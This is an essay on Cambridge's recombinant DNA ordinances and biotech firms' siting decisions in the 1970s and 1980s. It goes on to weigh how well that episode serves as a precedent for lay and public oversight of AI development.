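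Privately, Biogen saw far fewer options. Scheffler found internal documents in which the company's American scientific advisers called being close to MIT or Harvard "of key importance", which more or less meant Cambridge. Biogen's finance chief had found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden had raised concerns about the work. He knew that Cambridge's rules were stricter than those elsewhere, but he wrote that "the battle […] has been fought" in Cambridge, while the surrounding communities were uncertain.

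The city now had to regulate much larger volumes of bacteria. University researchers generally grew less than 10 litres at a time, while a pilot plant would need at least ten times as much and a full factory thousands of litres. A former member of the review board told one hearing that she and her neighbours in East Cambridge were "very, very frightened". The reconvened board found that many buildings near the site used wooden sewer pipes more than 100 years old, which were known for leaking into basements. Biogen affirmed that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it into the sewers. The problem with the pipes was a good argument for having residents on the board, since a visiting expert on plasmids would have had no reason to know about it.

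Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees. It refused an annual review of its permit, because the city could then shut a plant on which the company had spent millions of dollars. Vellucci wanted to bar private firms from P3 work, complaining that "all this DNA work is for the money now". In April 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci against. It set up a separate process for large-scale work and made companies pay to comply with its safety provisions. Biogen got an annual inspection instead of an annual permit review, and its president said the law contained "no surprises".

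An early accident under the new arrangement showed that a written procedure could not guarantee containment, and also that a company could make a mistake and still stay in Cambridge if it was willing to answer for it. On 4 June 1982, while Biogen was negotiating to build a pilot plant, one of its technicians mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. At a hearing in 1980 Vellucci had asked whether the company would dump its waste in the city's sewers. Biogen said that the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president had to take water samples from nearby drains and answer to city officials. The company still got its plant, which opened a year later.

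### The Genetics Institute's search for a home

Ptashne had meanwhile started his own company, the Genetics Institute. Harvard considered investing in it, but the plan fell through and he found private backers. In late 1980 the company picked a former silversmith's building in Somerville, a short trip from Harvard. Somerville had no recombinant DNA rules because it had no university laboratories doing the work.

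The company made a bad first impression. Its letter to the city blamed earlier fears on "left wing radicals" and publicity-seeking politicians. Ptashne said he was willing to swallow anything made in the laboratory. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and one alderman asked how people in Somerville were supposed to feel if the subject had frightened scientists five years earlier. The aldermen would not grant a permit and seemed ready to ban the research, so the company gave up on the site.

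The Genetics Institute then tried to rent space from a hospital in Boston. Residents of the nearby Mission Hill neighbourhood had spent years fighting a diesel power plant for the area's medical institutions, and they soon linked the two projects in their flyers. The city council passed rules much like Cambridge's 1981 ordinance, and the company opened its laboratory. But the building had no room for manufacturing, and in 1982 the company moved to Cambridge.

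The company's chief executive, Gabriel Schmergel, recalled that Vellucci told him privately before the vote on its new site, "I'm going to roast you [...] but don't worry I want you here." Cambridge had lost many of its factories, and a 1980 state law had limited residential property taxes, which gave cities a strong reason to attract businesses. In 1983 Vellucci came to the ribbon-cutting for Biogen's plant and joked that its treasurer was on his way to pay the city's taxes. His welcome was consistent with what he had always said, that pressure on powerful institutions could make them useful to the city. Biogen was paying taxes and submitting to inspections.

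### Could a city overrule Washington?

Cities remained unsure how far their powers went until a court case about chemical weapons. Arthur D. Little, a Cambridge consulting firm, had contracts with the US Department of Defense to test small quantities of chemical warfare agents. Its laboratory met every federal and state standard but was within several hundred feet of homes and shops. In March 1984 the city's health commissioner banned the testing, storage, transport and disposal of five of the agents, and the firm sued.

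The city had hired consultants, who estimated the hazard but declined to call it acceptable or unacceptable. A scientific advisory committee then judged it unacceptable in such a crowded city. In *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985), the state's highest court upheld the ban, with one judge dissenting. The court held that federal laws on chemical weapons research did not override the ban, because Congress had neither clearly contradicted the city's regulation nor shown that it meant to keep states from regulating the field. The firm also failed to meet its burden of showing that no conceivable ground supported the ban.

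Although the case did not involve recombinant DNA, it strengthened the legal basis for local DNA rules, which rested on the same public health powers. Congress could still pass a law to override them. The decision was only partly good for supporters of public participation, because it confirmed the power of a health official as much as that of Cambridge residents. The court found that the commissioner did not have to hold a hearing or give reasons before issuing the regulation.

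### Did public oversight create the biotechnology industry?

Some people in Cambridge now credit the rules with the city's later success. Sam Lipson, who chairs the successor to the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, told Cambridge Day that the city's oversight helped attract Biogen, and that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. But Lipson runs that oversight, and the number of permits doesn't explain why the companies came. Biogen's internal documents are better evidence because the company wrote them at the time for its own use and had no reason to flatter the city.

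Lenders also wanted settled rules. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to other uses, so banks did not want a borrower to face neighbourhood opposition halfway through construction. Scheffler reports that financial institutions and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had been through the city's approval process. When Repligen, another young company, needed a working laboratory by 23 January 1986 to keep to its business plan, the committee scheduled the final inspection for 21 January. Repligen's landlord was David Clem, the former councillor who had questioned Ptashne at the 1976 hearings.

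Even so, two-thirds of companies in a 1990 survey worried that local rules would be an obstacle. They most feared that a town would start writing its rules after they had arrived, as Somerville had. For a company about to borrow millions of dollars, a strict rule that stayed the same could be less risky than no rule.

California's experience seriously weakens the larger claim. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation in places like Berkeley, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville for similar reasons. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them. In 1982, The New York Times attributed California's rapid early growth to its lighter regulation. Whether or not that was the reason, a large biotechnology industry could grow without anything like Cambridge's oversight.

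Both regions had leading universities. Biogen's advisers first wanted to be near Harvard or MIT, and considered the rules afterwards. The Genetics Institute wanted to be within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport, and its first two choices were cities that had no recombinant DNA rules when it approached them. Cambridge also had empty land across the street from Biogen's laboratory, cleared for a NASA headquarters that never came. A city agency helped arrange a $4.5 million construction loan for Biogen.

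The rules probably helped Cambridge attract firms that already wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and might otherwise have gone a mile or two away. The evidence for this comes largely from the stories of two companies, and it is hard to separate the effect of the ordinance from that of the public argument before it. Biogen may have valued the rules themselves, or just a city where people had already finished arguing about recombinant DNA.

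The industry later also influenced the rules. In April 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment saw little, if any, effort to pass new local laws, but about 90 Massachusetts communities had them by 2024. Many adopted them to attract biotechnology companies, with encouragement from the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group. The council offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, and from 2009 it rated communities from bronze to platinum on their readiness for the industry. Passing a Cambridge-style ordinance was the clearest way to reach platinum. The council's model gave local boards of health, rather than public hearings, the power to approve projects.

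## How do writers on AI governance use the episode, and does the comparison hold?

The biotechnology industry came to value Cambridge's rules because they were settled, but writers on AI are more interested in who made them. They argue that if nurses, a structural engineer and a member of a neighbourhood committee could help set the rules for gene splicing, people outside the AI companies should help set the rules for AI.

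### Three arguments from Cambridge

The most detailed version comes from the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser, in *We’ve Been Here Before*. They compare Cambridge with the secrecy around nuclear weapons and with the spread of the polygraph, or lie detector. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Experts are bad at predicting how other people will use a new technology or react to it.
2. Voluntary restraint by researchers has rarely, if ever, been enough once a powerful technology has left the laboratory.
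3. Where outsiders shared in making the rules, as in Cambridge, the public came to trust the research and it flourished.
4. So self-regulation is not enough for AI. Oversight must extend beyond researchers, and reviews must recur as the technology changes.

The nuclear case illustrates the first two premises. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to hold back their papers on nuclear fission, but some refused. When such papers later became scarcer in an American journal, Soviet physicists took this to confirm that a bomb was possible and pressed their government to act. No board like Cambridge's ever reviewed the polygraph. Judges were wary of it, but a 1983 estimate found that it was used in hiring more than a million times a year in the United States, although there was little evidence that it worked.

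Cambridge is the success story of the three, but it supports only part of the argument. Scientists kept to their voluntary moratorium of 1974, and places that relied on the NIH guidelines alone seem to have come to no harm, but the scientists had not won their neighbours' trust. The episode is therefore better evidence that outside oversight builds trust than that it prevents accidents. It also weakens the case for recurring reviews, since the city repealed its own ordinance by mistake and took two years to notice. Aidinoff and Kaiser do warn that such work is hard to sustain, and *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of their essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, concedes that no historical case is a perfect analogy.

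Michael John Gorman, the director of the MIT Museum, organised the museum's symposium of 12 June 2026 with Scheffler and Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University. Historians, scientists, policymakers and journalists were to discuss who raises the alarm about a new technology and how institutions respond, according to the museum's announcement, *Existential Risk, Emerging Technology, and Democracy*. The symposium accompanied the premiere of *No Recombination Without Representation*, a play that restaged the first hearing in the council's own chamber.

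Gorman's article in the Observer, an online magazine, followed in July. In a passage quoted by MIT News, he wrote that people in the AI debate assume the only options are "reckless acceleration or fearful prohibition". Cambridge took neither option. Its residents weighed the risk, and the city ended up with both safety and a thriving industry. Gorman concludes that society can trust the public with AI too. The alternative, he writes, is to leave the future to "the very people who admit they cannot control what they have made" (extract in MIT Program in Science, Technology, and Society, *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer*, 2026).

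Cambridge did find a path between a free-for-all and a ban, but scientists had already drafted one in the NIH guidelines. The residents made it somewhat safer and extended it to everyone in the city. In GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), the former councillor David Clem says the council only ruled out P4 work and applied the NIH's standards to privately funded research. Gorman talks of ordinary people weighing "an existential risk", but the city manager had asked the board about public health in Cambridge. Clem's account is closer to the ordinance than Gorman's, though it understates the health monitoring and the weakened bacteria.

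Gorman's point about trust is better supported, since both a critic of the laboratory and a biotech founder still approve of Cambridge's rules fifty years later. Jonathan King, who testified against the laboratory, told GBH News that he would have liked stronger rules but that these were a step forward for public and occupational health. Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate who co-founded Biogen, praised them for removing uncertainty.

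Clem, a councillor himself, also credits the board with slowing everything down and taking the issue away from grandstanding councillors. This complicates the idea of a path through "the public", because Vellucci was an elected representative too, and he wanted a ban. The moderate answer came from a small group of residents who had months to study the question.

Campos's argument depends less on how the episode turned out. His essay "Recombining Representation" appeared in *Science* in 2026, in an issue marking 250 years since the founding of the United States. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* presents it as a study of who has standing to shape a technology that could remake society. The banner at the hearing borrowed a slogan from the American Revolution, and its reasoning, that people who must live with the consequences of a decision are entitled to a share in making it, carries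 over easily to AI. Cambridge residents would have lived with the consequences of an escape from the laboratory, so they were entitled to a say even though they were not biologists. Nearly everyone has the same claim over AI because it will affect nearly everyone.

If this is right, it doesn't matter that the bacteria turned out to be harmless, or whether the board chose good rules, because a taxpayer is entitled to a vote even if he votes foolishly. It is harder to decide what the claim requires. The colonists wanted elected representatives, and Americans already have a Congress that could regulate AI. A critic could say that this is all the representation anyone is owed. Cambridge suggests that elected representatives may not be enough. Its elected councillors felt unable to judge the dispute and needed people who could spend 75 hours listening to it.

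### Why not Asilomar?

People in AI who look to the recombinant DNA controversy for a model choose Asilomar more often than the Cambridge hearings. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held an invitation-only conference at the same Californian site. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 voluntary commitments. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and more than 30,000 people signed it.

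Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to this approach. The organisers chose who attended, and those people chose what to discuss. Prominent critics of the industry were missing, while many of those involved had a financial stake in AI. The paper takes its title from Ben Hurlbut, a scholar of science and democracy, who argued in 2015 that the Asilomar model, in which experts decide what the problem is and the public finds out afterwards, gets democracy wrong. Hurlbut thinks that a shared idea of the public good should guide technology, and that the people who stand to profit from it should not decide alone.

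Some of the original organisers also came to doubt the model. Many of them attended an anniversary meeting in 2000, which concluded that the model no longer suited new technologies because opinion had become polarised and commercial money had created conflicts of interest. Paul Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominated a field, it would "simply be too late".

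Cambridge looks much better on these points, since the city manager had kept both camps off the board. But Blue and Hogan also complain that Asilomar-style meetings confine debate to safety and consequences and leave out the purposes of the research. The Cambridge board had the same limit, and its members said so in their report. Blue and Hogan also criticize the AI conference for dwelling on speculative future dangers at the expense of present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. That is a dispute about which risks matter most, and a panel of residents might well have sided with the conference.

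The contrast with Asilomar can also be overstated. Vellucci would have had no reason to hold a hearing without the scientists' warnings, and the board based its rules on guidelines that had grown out of the Asilomar meeting. Berg attributed that meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that experts could address. Asilomar also had the support of a federal agency, whereas the 23 AI principles stayed voluntary. The AI conference had neither a lay panel nor a body with the power to enforce its conclusions, and either would have improved it.

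### Where the comparison strains

Gorman concedes that recombinant DNA was "a contained problem in a handful of laboratories", while AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms. An inspector could visit Harvard's laboratory and check the air pressure, but nobody can learn what an AI model will do by visiting the building where a company trained it. The people the model harms may also live on another continent.

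The best reply is that the hazard feared in 1976 was not local either. Daniel Branton of Harvard said at the time that an escaped organism would be a problem for the world. The council still acted on behalf of the people it represented, and Aidinoff and Kaiser list similar local efforts in Bloomington, Madison, Princeton, Berkeley and San Diego. A national government could likewise regulate the AI models that companies build or sell in its territory. This reply supports the principle that those exposed to a risk should have a say, but it doesn't justify regulation by a city, because a Cambridge ordinance on AI models would do very little for its residents if everyone could still use the same models in Boston.

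The two cases also differ in how the research is funded. The NIH had leverage over researchers because it gave them grants, and no agency has the same leverage over AI companies that raise their own capital. The precedent is still encouraging on this point, because the Cambridge ordinance applied regardless of who funded the work, and Biogen later accepted the city's terms. Berg was therefore probably too pessimistic about what regulators can do once companies arrive.

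The Cambridge council could add a few precautions to the NIH's detailed guidelines instead of writing technical rules from scratch. A legislature that wanted to do the same for AI would need an equally detailed text to start from. If the AI companies' own safety policies are the best text available, the legislature would again be relying on self-regulation, at least for its first draft.

Researchers can also leave, as Walter Gilbert did when Cambridge's rules threatened to delay his work, but Biogen accepted stricter rules to be near MIT and Harvard. AI companies depend on skilled staff, specialised chips, large amounts of electricity and paying customers, and few places offer all of these. A country with a large market can also set conditions for models built elsewhere, while Cambridge could not set conditions for DNA experiments done outside the city.

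This reply works for modest rules, but not for a long halt. When Cambridge paused its P3 and P4 research for seven months, biologists elsewhere carried on, and the main losers were a few laboratories at Harvard and MIT. If one country paused its AI research and its less careful rivals did not, everyone could end up less safe. The Cambridge moratorium is almost no guide to that problem, because nobody in 1976 thought it would endanger the world if Stanford cloned a gene before Harvard did.

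The board's job was also unusually manageable, because it had four months to answer one narrow question about one city. "Is AI safe?" is a much broader question, and companies would release new models before a panel could answer it. The obvious remedy is to ask something narrower, such as whether a company's safeguards are good enough for it to release a particular model. Cambridge also narrowed the question in 1980, when it recalled the board to consider manufacturing.

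Access to evidence is harder to arrange. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that outsiders struggle to understand AI partly because of corporate secrecy, along with its technical complexity and the difficulty of explaining what the systems do. The Cambridge board could rely on professors and technicians to contradict one another in public. An AI company's employees may disagree just as much, but the company owns the results of its internal tests, so a modern panel would need a legal right to see them.

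The most serious weakness of the precedent is that the feared harm never appeared. A review can fail by blocking harmless research or by approving dangerous research, and Cambridge is good evidence about the first kind of failure. Nine councillors and a board of residents allowed research that was in fact safe, even though the city's mayor was talking about Frankenstein. Scientists who had predicted panic were wrong. But the episode cannot show that residents would have caught a real danger, because as far as anyone knows there was none.

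One can reply that it is unfair to judge a decision by facts that came out later. The board faced real uncertainty and gained some extra safety while giving up little, which was sensible whatever the bacteria turned out to do. That is a good defence of the board, but the episode still provides no evidence about how lay people perform when the hazard is real.

Aidinoff and Kaiser also offer a closer comparison. After revelations about abusive medical studies, including one that followed Black men with syphilis in Alabama, Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. It required local boards to review federally funded research on human subjects, and each board had to include at least one member to represent non-scientific concerns. In this case the danger was real, and lay people got a permanent seat. But experts usually outnumbered them, so it is hard to tell how much of the protection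 came from the lay members.

### Who has a say over AI now?

The Cambridge board could only advise, but an elected council could turn its advice into law, and the universities had agreed to pause the disputed experiments in the meantime. Current arrangements for AI tend to include only some of these elements.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes an exercise that year in which the AI company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on the results, so the participants affected the technology more directly than most survey respondents do. But the company decided how to turn their votes into training principles, and nothing obliged it to use the model in its products. Harvard, by contrast, did not appoint the Cambridge board and had no right to ignore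 it.

The US government's current plan relies on auditors. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), classes the underlying White House accord as a set of voluntary commitments. An outside auditor is better than a company checking its own work, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, so Councillor Duehay's 1977 objection that an institution should not pay for its own regulation applies here too. The announced terms reserve no role for lay people.

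Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes more forceful measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026): mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| | Who reviews the risk | Are lay people involved? | Must anyone act on the result? |
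|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge review board, 1976 | Residents chosen by the city manager | Yes | No, but the council could make the advice law |
| Anthropic's public consultation, 2023 | No risk review; about 1,000 Americans voted on principles | Yes | No, the company decided |
| White House accord, 2026 | Auditors hired by the companies | No role announced | No, the commitments are voluntary |
| Amodei's proposal, 2026 | Companies, outside testers and evaluators | No role proposed | Yes, the government could block training |

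Amodei's proposal would give the government something like the Cambridge council's power to stop the work, but it would leave the judgement of risk to specialists. That leaves it open to the charge of "regulatory capture", which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made against the plan, according to Axios (December 2026) in *AI leaders beg*. Clem had a similar worry about the NIH guidelines in 1976. One way to address it would be a panel of people with no stake in the industry. At the Cambridge board's pace, they could hear roughly 40 to 55 hours of testimony during the proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days.
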